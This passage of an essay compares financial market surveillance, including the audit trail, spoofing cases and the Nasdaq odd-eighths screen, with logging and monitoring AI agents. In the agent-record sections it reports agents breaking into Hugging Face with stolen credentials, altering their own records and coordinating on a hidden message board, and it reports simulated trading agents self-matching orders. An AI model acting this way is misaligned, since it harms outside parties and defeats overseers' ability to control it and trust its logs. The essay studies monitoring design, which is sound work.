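The 2012 rule required the exchanges and FINRA to build a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016, but in September 2023 Crenshaw, then a commissioner, wrote that full implementation had "yet to be realized". An SEC (2026) fact sheet lists the system as implemented and OATS as retired.

Brokers and exchanges report when they received, created, passed on, changed, cancelled or traded each order. They also report its terms, the firms that handled it, and the price and size of any trade. Each firm labels the order in its own way, so the central system has to link the labels. If a broker records an order as A1 and the exchange that receives it records it as B7, the system uses both firms' reports of the handover to connect the two labels, then gives the whole chain one number. This solves the problem of duplicates,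 which the SEC's staff could not solve in 2010.

Firms must also synchronise their clocks. A spoofer sells before cancelling the false buy orders. If one exchange's clock runs a second slow, the cancellation can appear to come before the sale, and the record no longer shows the pattern.

Finally, every customer has an identifier that stays the same at every broker. An analyst can use it to find a person who trades with themselves through two accounts, but it is less useful for finding two friends who trade with each other.

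The audit trail covers shares and listed options but not futures. In 2017 Cook argued that surveillance should include futures "at some point". The SEC expected that the audit trail would have greatly shortened its work in 2010, which is plausible, but the system did not yet exist when the SEC made this forecast. Investigators would still have had to join its stock data to a separate futures record to find out which market moved first.

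### Cost, privacy and the review of 2026

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the central database would cost $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was far higher, at about $249 million, mainly because trading grew, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026). The system took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, or roughly 610 billion per trading day. Cloud fees hardly changed over those years, so the fee per million events fell from about $1.25 to 88 cents. Savings brought the 2025 budget down to $188 million, and PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) puts the 2026 budget at roughly $156 million.

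The privacy objection is that the database held personal details of people suspected of nothing, and a thief might have been able to steal them all at once. In January 2026 the SEC ended the reporting of names, addresses and birth dates and ordered the deletion of those already collected. The system kept anonymised customer identifiers, as PolicyRisk notes, so an analyst can still see that one person placed orders through five brokers but has to ask a broker who that person is.

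Nobody had worked out quite how regulators would request the identity behind flagged trading. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers, banks and asset managers, raised this as its biggest concern in *Notice of Filing of Amendment to the NMS Plan Governing the CAT*. In June SIFMA (2026) proposed a secure central system for these requests, and asked the SEC to abolish the Blue Sheets for shares and listed options. This seems sensible, because most surveillance involves establishing that two orders came from the same person, and regulators need a name only for the few matters that survive a first review.

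In March 2026 the SEC approved further cuts. The system no longer has to produce a preliminary linked version of each day's orders by the following evening unless the SEC asks for one, and the final version comes on the fifth day. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) adds that data older than three years may now be deleted. For unknown schemes, deletion is more worrying than slower linking because it can make an investigation impossible rather than just delay it. Sarao was charged almost five years after the 2010 crash.

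In April the review widened to the whole system. The SEC (2026) questioned it on grounds of cost, privacy, civil liberties and security in a concept release, a document that asks the public for views before any proposal. The questions included whether to eliminate the system entirely, according to *The CAT's Ninth Life*, a summary by the law firm Katten. Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that favours stricter financial regulation, urged the SEC "not to dismantle the CAT any more than it already has".

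### FERC's data feeds

FERC chose a cheaper method. Since 2012 it has required the operators of six organised electricity markets to send it their bids, offers and market outcomes continuously, in whatever format each market already uses. FERC receives about 39 gigabytes a day in more than 1,664 tables. A year of this data, about 14 terabytes, would fit on one large hard disk.

The operators have little extra work, but FERC's staff have to learn the peculiarities of six databases. They started a project in 2020 to make the data easier to use and completed the resulting data warehouse in fiscal year 2025. The staff also receive trading data from a private exchange and part of the CFTC's data on large traders' positions, which help show who would gain from a lower price.

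Because the feeds are permanent, staff can write a new test after an investigation uncovers a new trick. When a storm or a price spike disrupts the market, they can develop special screens for it and request only the data the feeds lack. FERC collects data first and links them later, while the CAT's designers spent years trying to agree on the links beforehand. FERC's approach has much to recommend it when a record's future use is unknown, provided that the raw data contain enough information to make the links.

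### JPMorgan's missing venues

A firm can keep good records and still fail to feed them into its surveillance system. In March 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, fined JPMorgan $250 million, and the Federal Reserve fined it about $98 million. The Comptroller found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues around the world. In May the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined it a further $200 million, with an offset for the earlier fines. Much of the unmonitored trading that concerned the CFTC was on a single US exchange, where clients traded by algorithm through the bank's access. The bank had not checked whether the exchange's data was complete because it assumed that data straight from an exchange must be.

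JPMorgan said it had found no misconduct by its employees and no harm to clients or the market. The fines were for the gap in the data. A better detector would not have helped, because it would have received the same incomplete data. With no data from a venue, it would have produced no alerts, just as if there had been no misconduct there.

A firm can find gaps in its surveillance records by comparing the number of orders sent to each venue with the number that reached the surveillance system, then investigating any difference. A developer of AI agents can likewise compare the number of runs launched with the number of trajectories received. The developer also needs a list of every place where its agents run. OpenAI's monitors, for example, did not cover the tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face.

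### What to keep from an agent's run

An agent's final output is most like a trade, and its tool calls are most like orders. The lesson of 2010 is to keep the calls as well as the final output, including failed calls and abandoned plans. Each entry needs a time, the exact input and the exact result. The record should also identify the model version, the instructions, the credentials the agent used and the files and networks it could reach. Without this context, a reviewer may be unable to tell an innocent action from a harmful one.

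The log should come from outside the agent, because an agent may alter its own records, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Financial markets use a helpful precaution: the broker that sends an order and the exchange that receives it both report the handover. Similarly, a simple comparison of an agent's trajectory with the server's log will reveal any command that differs between them, even if the reviewer has never thought of this kind of forgery.

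Market records contain nothing like an AI agent's written reasoning, which a developer should keep even though it can mislead. A full record also allows experiments, such as Anthropic's re-runs of Mythos 5 with edited evidence, whereas nobody can rerun the market of 6 May 2010 without the large seller. To run such experiments, a developer must keep the old model as well as the text.

The EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest known break-in, so a developer that deleted its records after six months might never have found it. I expect the right period to be several years for agents that can act on outside systems, though there is too little history to fix a number.

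The main objection to recording everything is the volume of data. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. They argue that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call, retaining and processing the logs becomes impractical. They recommend recording less detail and concentrating on high-stakes agents, and point out that network engineers log perhaps one data packet in a thousand.

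Sampling works better for measuring traffic than for catching rare events. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs. If as many as ten of them had contained a break-in, a developer that kept one run in a thousand would have had about a 1 per cent chance of keeping any of the ten. Ranking agents by risk has a similar weakness, because someone has to know where the risk is. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves defend monitoring as a way to catch failures nobody can predict.

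Storing plain-text transcripts is much cheaper than reading them with an AI model. If each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic later searched takes up half a megabyte, and storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, the whole collection is about 240 terabytes and costs under $5,000 a month to store. Screenshots and copies of files would raise this considerably. Developers can economise on the reading. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of real-time checks from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and a more compute-intensive one on the small share it flagged.

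Privacy is a more serious obstacle to keeping agent records than it was for the CAT. The SEC could remove names and addresses because they were stored in separate fields. An agent's trajectory may contain a customer's emails, medical letters or bank statements anywhere in the text, and a program that strips them out will miss some and may destroy evidence. Strict limits on who may open a record, and for what reason, are probably more useful than trying to remove private information from it.

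### Linking agents that act together

An agent needs an identifier for the same reason a trader does. The record should show who set the task, which run started which other run, and which agents share credentials. These details would not have been enough to link OpenAI's agents, which were connected through an internal software service where they left messages. A developer that logs every shared file or service an agent reads or writes can search for such connections later, even if it did not anticipate that agents would leave messages there.

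Developers can do this only for their own agents. In July, Hugging Face had evidence of the attack and OpenAI had the trajectories, but for days neither company connected the two. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same split in ordinary business use, where several companies each hold part of the data about one agent's work and do not share it.

A combined record can reveal a pattern that no single broker could see or act on alone. In April 2016 FINRA began sending brokers reports of possible layering in the orders they handled. Some brokers had seen only part of a strategy and may not have known about the rest. A year later, Cook reported, layering exceptions in FINRA's alerts had fallen by 82 per cent, though some of the traders may have switched to methods that FINRA did not yet look for.

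For agents, Srikumar and Nguyen propose a common format for recording which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with rules on access and retention built in from the start. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists more than a dozen commercial products that already record agents. A common format would let a company compare records from several of these products, but it would not oblige anyone to share their records.

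Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), proposed identifiers that would let a website or other service recognize an AI agent and the system behind it. They also warned about the risks to privacy and the power this visibility gives whoever holds the data. A permanent identifier could let companies piece together everything a person's agent does for that person. The arrangement SIFMA wants for traders would reduce this risk if applied to agents, because the service would see a code that only the developer could link to a user, and only on a justified request.

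Identifiers would help most with agents that cause harm without trying to hide. An agent that breaks in with stolen credentials, as OpenAI's did, has a strong reason to drop its identifier. A stock trader can't easily avoid being identified, because orders have to pass through a broker, who must report them. The internet has no equivalent intermediary. Individual services could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would first need a way to tell an unidentified agent from a person.

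## Alert rules for known patterns and the case of spoofing

Most surveillance software searches trading records for patterns that people have already seen and described. Careful work can improve such a search, and the figures published by the designers of NASD's SONAR show how much it improved on the system it replaced. Spoofing is a less encouraging case, because regulators took years to start looking for it even though traders had a name for it and some had complained about it.

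### How SONAR chose its alerts

NASD built SONAR to find insider trading and fraud, especially "pump and dump" schemes, in which promoters talk up a stock and then sell it to the people they have persuaded. It replaced Stock Watch Automated Tracking (SWAT), which dated from 1988. According to Goldberg and colleagues, two teams, each with up to a dozen analysts, had to watch the roughly 16,000 securities that traded each day.

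SONAR first used hand-written rules to extract more than 90 kinds of fact or event, such as a merger or a new product, from news stories and company filings. It matched company names to stock symbols and checked whether it had already extracted the same event. Insiders have an advantage only until the news first comes out, so a second news agency repeating an old story is no reason to raise an alert.

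SONAR then measured each security's price, return and volume. For stocks that tend to follow the market, it subtracted the part of the return that the market explained. It estimated when an insider might have started buying by comparing a short-term and a long-term moving average of the price. The short-term average reacts faster, so a new trend has probably begun when the two cross. Suppose a stock trades around $20, starts to climb early in the month and jumps to $30 on merger news two weeks later. SONAR would identify roughly when the climb started and calculate what someone who bought then would have gained.

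These measurements became the features in the logistic score. For example, a simple equation might have two features, the size of the day's return in standard deviations and merger news (1 if there is any, 0 if not), with weights of 1 and 3 and a w₀ of −5. A stock that rises by four standard deviations without news scores 1 / (1 + e¹) = 0.27. With merger news it scores 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If the threshold is 0.5, only the stock with news produces an alert. SONAR used about 15 such equations, each for one concern in one part of the market, such as insider trading in small companies.

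This kind of equation can't take other alerts into account and can't easily include everything an analyst knows. NASD therefore added expert rules that ran after the score was calculated. The first set dealt with brokers who trade ahead of their own research reports. When SONAR found a research report in the news, it checked whether a few brokers had handled an unusual share of the trading in the stock the report covered. NASD preferred written rules to machine learning wherever rules were feasible, because analysts have to document their investigations and need to know why the system picked a stock.

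NASD set the thresholds according to how many alerts its analysts could evaluate. As alert quality improved, it could lower a threshold and let more marginal alerts through. Staff also used their weekly meetings to discuss new scenarios and try out rules for them. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, for instance, some companies touted "anti-bioterror" products to inflate their share prices. NASD set up a search for such claims and found at least three companies that the SEC then took to court. The fraud was an old one with a new theme, so analysts knew what to search for as soon as someone thought of the theme.

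### How well SONAR worked

In four months, SWAT produced 10,247 alerts, and analysts chose 59 (0.58 per cent) for review. In a different four-month period, SONAR produced 4,829 alerts, and analysts chose 180 (3.73 per cent). Some of the increase probably came from the market, because SONAR's period included a significant downturn, which Goldberg and colleagues expect to have brought more fraud and more insider selling ahead of bad news. But even if analysts had chosen only 59 of SONAR's alerts, the share would have been 1.2 per cent, about twice SWAT's.

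One of the weekly recalibrations gave much more impressive figures:

| Analysts' verdict | SONAR gave no alert | SONAR gave an alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 105 | 7 | 112 |
| Wanted | 5 | 84 | 89 |

SONAR classified 94 per cent of these 201 cases correctly. SWAT had never exceeded about 60 per cent, and Goldberg and colleagues attribute the difference to the addition of news. Of the 91 alerts in the table, 84 were wanted, an apparent precision of 92 per cent.

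Live use was very different, mainly because the base rate of wanted cases was much lower than in the sample, where nearly half the cases were wanted. If 20 of the 16,000 securities traded on a given day deserved an alert, and SONAR caught the same share of wanted cases as in the table, it would find 19 of them. If it also raised alerts on the same share of unwanted cases, 7 in 112, it would produce about 1,000 false positives, and precision would be under 2 per cent.

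SONAR's actual 50 to 60 alerts a day imply a false-positive rate below 0.4 per cent across the whole market. The rate in the table is higher because the sample consisted of alerts and near-alerts, which are the hardest cases to separate, while most securities on most days are far from the threshold. The table is therefore a poor guide to live use in both directions. "Wanted" also meant only that analysts were glad to have the alert, and many wanted alerts will have had innocent explanations.

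The five misses are even less informative about what SONAR missed in the market, because they were near-alerts and already looked suspicious in some way. If insiders had found a way to trade that scored close to zero, no analyst would have seen it in the weekly sample, and it could not have been used to improve the equations.

SONAR was also limited by its features, which covered one security on one day at a time. A spoofer may push a price down by two cents and let it recover within a second, which leaves almost no trace in a daily summary. SONAR was not designed to catch spoofing, and NASD had other systems for other abuses.

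### Spoofing before it was a crime

In Chicago's trading pits, where people shouted their bids to one another, spoofing was a form of bluffing. A former pit trader told the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2015), in *Spoofing*, that colleagues saw it as "boys will be boys" and in some ways admired it. This attitude continued for a while after trading left the pits. MacKenzie cites an exchange's head of surveillance, who recalled that people used to blame the programmer whose algorithm was so easy to fool.

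The law gave US regulators little reason to look for spoofing. *Spoofing and Layering* (Mark, 2021) explains that to prove manipulation, the CFTC had to show that a trader could influence the price, specifically intended to do so, and caused an artificial price. From 1974 to 2009, the CFTC won only one contested manipulation case in the futures markets. It brought some early spoofing cases, but all of them settled. British firms rarely reported manipulation of any kind. In 2007 they submitted 328 suspicious transaction reports, of which 20 concerned manipulation or similar abuses (FCA, *Market Watch*, 2013).

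Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in July 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its reform of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The Act defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Mark found no committee report, testimony or floor debate about the provision, only one senator's remark that the CFTC had asked for powers over disruptive trading. The ban also covers whatever is "commonly known to the trade as" spoofing, so Congress took the category from traders.

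Spoofing was therefore not strictly an unknown failure mode, since many people could have described it in 2009. But those running surveillance lacked a clear rule against it, and some did not see it as something to search for.

### Michael Coscia's program

Michael Coscia was the first trader the CFTC punished under the new ban. He wrote a spoofing program and, according to the CFTC, used it from 8 August to 18 October 2011. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) describes one cycle in Brent crude oil futures on the ICE Futures Europe exchange. The best bid was $115.86 and the best offer $115.88. The program placed a small order to buy 17 contracts at $115.86. Within a quarter of a second it added sell orders for 122, 85 and 54 contracts, at $115.89, $115.88 and $115.87. This looked like heavy supply, so other traders lowered their offers and sold Coscia the 17 contracts at $115.86. The program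 immediately cancelled the large orders, then did the same in reverse and sold the 17 contracts at $115.88. The cycle made $340 in less than a second, and Coscia often repeated it hundreds of times a day.

Only 0.1 per cent of his large Brent orders traded in full, compared with 44.5 per cent of his small ones. The best evidence of intent was that the program was designed to cancel all the remaining large orders if any part of one traded, but to cancel nothing if part of the small order traded.

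ICE investigated and identified the pattern with a monitoring tool, and Coscia stopped when he learned of the exchange's concerns. By then, at least one significant trading firm had left the exchange because of him. ICE had some help from earlier regulatory action, since the British regulator had issued guidance on layering in 2009 and announced a penalty for it against the firm Swift Trade in August 2011.

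The regulators took much longer than the exchange. The CFTC (2013) announced its settlement with Coscia 21 months after he stopped spoofing. The terms were a $2.8 million payment and a one-year trading ban. A jury convicted him in 2015, and he received three years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction two years later (Cleary Gottlieb, *Seventh Circuit Upholds First-Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction*, 2017). MacKenzie's *Spoofing* (2022) argues that this first indictment and jail sentence made the older, ambivalent attitude to spoofing untenable.

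### The warnings about Navinder Sarao

Sarao traded E-mini futures on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) from his home in west London. The first warning about him came from the exchange. According to an FBI agent's affidavit in the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015), CME contacted Sarao in March 2009 about orders he had entered and cancelled before the market opened.

That June he asked his broker to help him add a "cancel if close" function to his trading software that would withdraw an order whenever the market approached it. The resulting program kept several very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them as the market moved. These orders almost never traded.

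On 23 March 2010 CME told Sarao's broker that his account had produced 1,613 error messages in five minutes. According to the affidavit, these probably came from other traders trying to trade with orders he had already cancelled. The broker's compliance staff saw that he was deleting a "huge amount of orders a second", and a colleague told Sarao this was not allowed. He apologised and said he had only been showing a friend what high-frequency traders did all day.

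On 6 May, the day of the crash, CME wrote to remind him that he must enter orders in good faith. The letter was about orders he had entered before the market opened in 2008 and 2009. That day his program ran for more than two hours, and its orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all visible E-mini sell orders. He modified orders for more than 20 million contracts during the day, more than the rest of the market combined. In July the German exchange Eurex asked whether he deleted orders by hand or automatically, and he answered that he did it all by hand.

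The official investigators of the crash had the data to rank E-mini traders by the volume of orders they changed on 6 May. Sarao would have been at the top, and each of his orders carried a code that identified him. James Moser, then the CFTC's acting chief economist, oversaw the agency's report and told Bloomberg that spoofing had not been a major focus for them, according to Treasury & Risk (2015). The investigators were not yet used to reading an order book and phoned CME daily to ask what its messages meant. While they were still investigating, Congress passed the ban on spoofing that the CFTC had requested.

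The case seems to have started with an outsider. The law firm Hagens Berman says an anonymous client spent hundreds of hours analysing market data and took the results to the CFTC. The firm has an interest in presenting the client's role as important, since whistleblowers can receive a share of the penalties. By May 2014 the CFTC was questioning Sarao through the FCA. British police arrested him in April 2015, and in 2016 he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash, according to the CFTC (2016).

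How much Sarao contributed to the crash is uncertain. US authorities say he was one cause among others. MacKenzie points out that he cancelled his main sell orders about a minute before the worst of the fall, which should have relieved the pressure on prices.

Most of the delay in this case came between CME's warning and a regulator's recognition of the scheme. CME sent its message about the cancelled orders about nine months after Sarao started work on his program. It may then have taken more than four years for a regulator to recognise the scheme, depending on when the tip arrived. The arrest followed within eleven months of the FCA's questions. CME had noticed the orders he placed before the market opened and his many cancellations, but it seems to have treated them as separate breaches of good conduct rather than signs of one scheme.

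### When dedicated detection arrived

No single date marks the start of spoofing detection at exchanges. When ICE investigated Coscia, it had a tool that could identify layering. At two exchanges owned by CME's parent company, staff opened ten spoofing investigations in the year to July 2013, and in 2014 the CFTC was still recommending that they "continue to develop strategies" for detection. In 2015 the CFTC's head of enforcement said that the agency received several spoofing complaints a week. Sarao himself sent CME more than 100 complaints about other traders, according to Business Insider's *The trader blamed for the 'flash crash' tried to blow the whistle*.

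Enforcement came later still. The law firm Milbank's *Spoofing under US & UK law* counts 20 people whom US prosecutors charged with spoofing derivatives after the ban took effect, 16 of them in 2018 or later. Spoofing continues. *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME* (Banares, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the CFTC penalised a Colorado trader for spoofing the same E-mini contract that Sarao had traded.

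Coscia's scheme lasted ten weeks, while Sarao's continued for years after the ban. This suggests that a ban does little until someone searches for the banned pattern, though two cases on different exchanges are weak evidence.

### Writing the rule

To search for spoofing, someone has to replace "intent to cancel" with things that a computer can check. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, give several such rules, which they wrote for a simulated market in which they test controls on AI trading agents. One is for layering. Consider a trade f by some account, and the same account's orders on the opposite side of the book. An order counts towards the rule if:

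- the account placed it before f and cancelled it after f;
- the order was less than 180 seconds old when the account cancelled it;
- less than a tenth of it had traded.

The account triggers an alert if its qualifying orders stood at three or more different prices.

Coscia's cycle meets all of these conditions. He placed three sell orders at three different prices before his purchase and cancelled them, unfilled, a few hundredths of a second after it.

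The rule might miss Sarao. On 27 April 2010 he placed five sell orders, changed them 1,967 times and cancelled them almost seven minutes later. If the software treats a modified order as the same order, most of these orders were too old to count. The rule would probably fire repeatedly if the software instead treats each modification as a cancellation and a new order. Whoever writes the rule has to choose how to treat modified orders, and may not think of this until a case like Sarao's appears.

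The rule would certainly miss what a trader at Mizuho Bank did, because there was no trade f for it to check. According to Mark, the CFTC penalised the bank in 2018 because the trader had placed spoof orders only to see how the market would react. The agency had alleged a genuine order on the other side in every earlier spoofing case, but it did not allege one in this case.

A looser rule would flag more honest traders. Some lawful orders are canceled automatically unless they trade at once, and "iceberg" orders legally display only part of their size. Firms that quote prices to buyers and sellers all day also cancel most of their orders.

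### AI monitors that work from a list

A monitor for AI agents can work from a list of known misbehaviours in much the same way. Nandi and colleagues tried this with two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 simulated trading sessions. The agents had honest tasks, such as buying 40 contracts cheaply or quoting prices on both sides of the market. The four misbehaviours on the list were a single oversized order, layering, a group of orders whose combined size is too large, and a self-match, in which an account trades with itself.

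Every alert in the study was for a self-match, in which an agent trades with itself. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions when it quoted prices with no other control in place. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30, and a gate that checked each order before it reached the market reduced it to zero. A list of known patterns is very good at catching this sort of problem, where the violation is easy to define and an agent commits it repeatedly.

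But the gate was bound to produce zero alerts, because it rejects exactly the orders that the self-match rule looks for. Nandi and colleagues stress that an absence of alerts does not establish that an agent complies. The gate also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trading by about 15 per cent. Of Sonnet's 89 rejections, 63 came from a limit on how many prices an agent could quote at once. That limit exists to prevent layering, but Sonnet was using several prices for ordinary market-making. The researchers also had programs search for profitable strategies, and some of the strategies they found manipulated prices without matching any entry on the list.

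Developers can broaden the entries by writing them as descriptions for an AI model to apply, much as Congress banned anything "of the character of" spoofing. The "git log" example suggests that this can work for misbehaviour that someone has described. Such a monitor may also detect preparations that a market rule can't. Prosecutors found Sarao's "cancel if close" request in his emails years later. If an agent wrote itself the same function, the code would be in its trajectory, and a monitor could flag it before the agent placed its first order.

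Developers can also add an entry on the day someone recognises a problem, and they can pause an agent on suspicion alone. The CFTC, by contrast, took three years to bring its first case under the spoofing ban, and it had to prove intent.

The harder problem is getting a behaviour onto the list of known patterns. Spoofing was eventually added partly because it cost other traders money, and some of them had the data and the motive to complain. People harmed by an AI agent may have neither. The behaviour may also be familiar to staff who see no harm in it, as spoofing was in the pits and the agents' message board was to OpenAI's responders in June 2026.

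Copying SONAR's weekly review exactly would not solve this, because its analysts saw only alerts and near-alerts. Developers could also review a random sample of trajectories that no rule had flagged. Such a sample is nearly useless for catching one-off disasters but useful for finding recurring behavior. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the message board in July. If 40,000 agents were running, a random sample of 200 trajectories would have included about six from the board.

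## Statistical screens that exposed unsuspected schemes

Reading a random sample of records helps only if the reader can tell that something is wrong, and in some schemes every record looks normal on its own. A screen examines many records together. In 1994 two finance professors used one to expose a practice on the Nasdaq stock market that had gone on for decades, even though none of the price quotes involved would have looked suspicious by itself.

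### How a screen works

The analyst begins by working out what honest behaviour should produce. If someone throws a fair die 600 times, for example, it should show about 100 sixes. The analyst then compares the departure from this expectation with the variation that chance alone would cause:

z = (observed − expected) / standard error

The standard error is the typical size of chance variation, here about 9 sixes. A count of 150 sixes gives a z of about 5.5, and a fair die would produce a count that high less than once in a million attempts. For a share of n independent records that should equal p₀ under honest behaviour, the standard error is √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). It shrinks as n grows, so an analyst with more records can detect smaller departures from p₀.

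A large z makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish cheating, since the die may be badly made. The analyst still has to think of innocent explanations, work out what else each one predicts, and check. Most disputes about screens concern this step or the expected value, which can come from theory, a comparison group or, in machine-learned anomaly detection, a model of past behaviour.

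### The odd eighths missing from Nasdaq

In the early 1990s most US share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. On Nasdaq, which the NASD owned and regulated, each dealer in a stock posted a price at which it would buy (the bid) and a higher price at which it would sell (the ask). Small investors usually bought at the lowest ask and sold at the highest bid. The gap between these prices, the inside spread, was a cost to investors and income to dealers. Popular stocks had as many as 60 dealers, so competition should have kept the spread narrow.

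*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined the 1991 quotes for 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq stocks. Four of the eight possible fractions of a dollar are odd (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8), so if dealers used all eighths equally, half of their quotes would be odd. For 70 of the 100 stocks, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted odd eighths. When every bid and ask is a multiple of 25 cents, the spread can't be less than 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

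An expected share of one half is too crude, however, because people prefer round numbers. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (Godek, 1996) put the even share at about 55 per cent on the New York Stock Exchange and the American Stock Exchange, where nobody alleged a scheme. If a stock there had 10,000 quotes and 45 per cent of them were odd, testing it against one half would give a z of −10, and an analyst using that test would flag almost every stock on the exchange.

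Christie and Schultz therefore compared their Nasdaq stocks with 100 stocks of similar price and market value on those two exchanges. Eisenbeiss (2002) restates the results in *Competition, Market Structure, and Market Imperfections*. Odd eighths made up more than 40 per cent of quotes in the comparison group but under 16 per cent on Nasdaq. Nasdaq dealers used odd eighths routinely in 30 stocks and almost never in the other 70. An odd-eighth quote in one of those 70 lasted less than two minutes on average, while even-eighth quotes lasted between 20 and 35 minutes.

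If 45 per cent of quotes are expected to be odd, a stock with 10,000 quotes, 1.6 per cent of them odd, has a z of about −87. This exaggerates the evidence because each of a dealer's quotes depends on the one before. But even if the 10,000 quotes held only as much information as 100 independent ones, z would be −8.7.

### The dealers' defence

The Los Angeles Times' *Study Suggests Collusion Among Brokerage Firms* (1994) broke the story on 26 May 1994, months before the paper appeared in a journal. Christie and Schultz said they had no conclusive proof of collusion but no other plausible explanation. Richard Ketchum, the NASD's chief operating officer, didn't dispute that spreads in the stocks studied were almost never below 25 cents, but he called the study "irresponsible". He said dealers needed wider spreads to cover their risk because many Nasdaq stocks were more volatile and less heavily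 traded than those on the older exchanges, and he cited Australian research in which spreads had settled naturally at a quarter.

Christie and Schultz had already tested whether trading activity and other factors that usually affect spreads explained the missing quotes, and found that they did not. They had also considered the economist Lawrence Harris's idea that traders use a coarse set of prices to save time on haggling, but it didn't explain the pattern either.

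Many economists remained unconvinced that Nasdaq dealers were colluding. In its *Statement on The Structure of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (1995), the Financial Economists Roundtable, a group of senior academics, accepted that Nasdaq spreads were wider than the usual economic factors could explain, but it doubted collusion because a cartel normally needs few members and high barriers to entry. Nasdaq had many dealers, and a securities firm could start dealing in a stock just by notifying the exchange. According to Cornerstone Research's *NASDAQ Market Makers Antitrust Litigation*, researchers hired by the dealers' lawyers went further and called collusion an "extraordinarily unlikely" explanation.

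The best innocent explanation was preferencing, in which a broker sends its customers' orders to a favoured dealer, who fills them at the best price that any dealer is showing. Dealers therefore have little reason to improve on that price, since doing so gains them few extra orders and reduces every dealer's profit, including their own. Preferencing could keep spreads wide without any agreement, but it is less clear why it would remove odd eighths, since a 25-cent spread can just as well run from $20⅛ to $20⅜. Godek argued that wide spreads and the choice of fractions naturally go together, but the tendency to round would have to be extraordinarily strong to remove nearly every odd quote in 70 stocks.

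### What investigators found

On 27 May, almost as soon as the study became public, dealers in Microsoft and some other large stocks began using odd eighths. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that virtually all the dealers in Microsoft and Apple switched together. The economics of trading Microsoft shares had not changed in a week. Publicity may not have been the only cause of the switch, because on 24 May the NASD and two trade associations had met more than 100 dealers' representatives to discuss wide spreads.

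Two federal investigations followed. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) describes a convention that traders had learned from their seniors for at least three decades. A dealer whose own bid and ask were 75 cents or more apart was supposed to quote only in even eighths. To use odd eighths, a dealer first had to narrow that gap, which was riskier. Traders who broke the convention got angry phone calls, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them.

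The department analysed 224 heavily traded stocks and listened to about 4,500 hours of traders' recorded phone calls. It regarded the parallel quotes as "some--but not conclusive" evidence of an illegal agreement, and also relied on the tapes, testimony and other evidence. It found no sign that all the dealers had ever met and agreed on the convention, and no witness could say how it began. Between December 1993 and March 1996, the average inside spread in these stocks fell from 44 to 32 cents.

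In August 1996, the SEC reported that dealers had kept their own buying and selling prices at least 75 cents apart in two-thirds of the 100 most active stocks, and had used odd eighths in those stocks less than 1.6 per cent of the time. Dealers also traded the same stocks with one another and with large investors on Instinet, an anonymous private system whose prices did not affect what dealers owed the public. There they used odd and even eighths almost equally. This is a better comparison than one with other exchanges because it holds both the stock and the dealer constant, so volatility, risk and a taste for round numbers can't explain the difference.

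The NASD could have run the same screen years earlier. At a meeting in June 1990, members of its trading committee described the convention as an "ethic" and decided that a trade association should deal with it. In June 1992 an NASD executive wrote a memo that mentioned the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads. The SEC found that the NASD took no appropriate action. As with spoofing, people in the trade were familiar with a practice that outsiders didn't know about.

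The Department of Justice settled with 24 firms on terms that included random monitoring. Each firm's compliance officer had to record and listen to 3.5 per cent of its traders' working hours, up to 70 hours a week, without telling the traders when. The screen had identified a problem in the quotes, but investigators had to listen to conversations to find out how dealers enforced the convention.

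Economists went on arguing about how much the convention had cost investors. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, studied 472 stocks that had moved from Nasdaq to one of the older exchanges. Spreads fell sharply after the move for stocks that dealers had quoted in even eighths. They should have stayed wide if they had reflected the cost of dealing in those stocks.

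Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, repeated the comparison with more stocks. Most of the stocks quoted in both odd and even eighths already had spreads near the 12.5-cent minimum, so their spreads could hardly fall. The larger percentage decrease in the even-eighth group came entirely from 21 thinly traded stocks with very wide spreads. With both extremes excluded, spreads fell more in the odd-and-even group. Benston accepts that some traders tried to fix prices but doubts that they succeeded.

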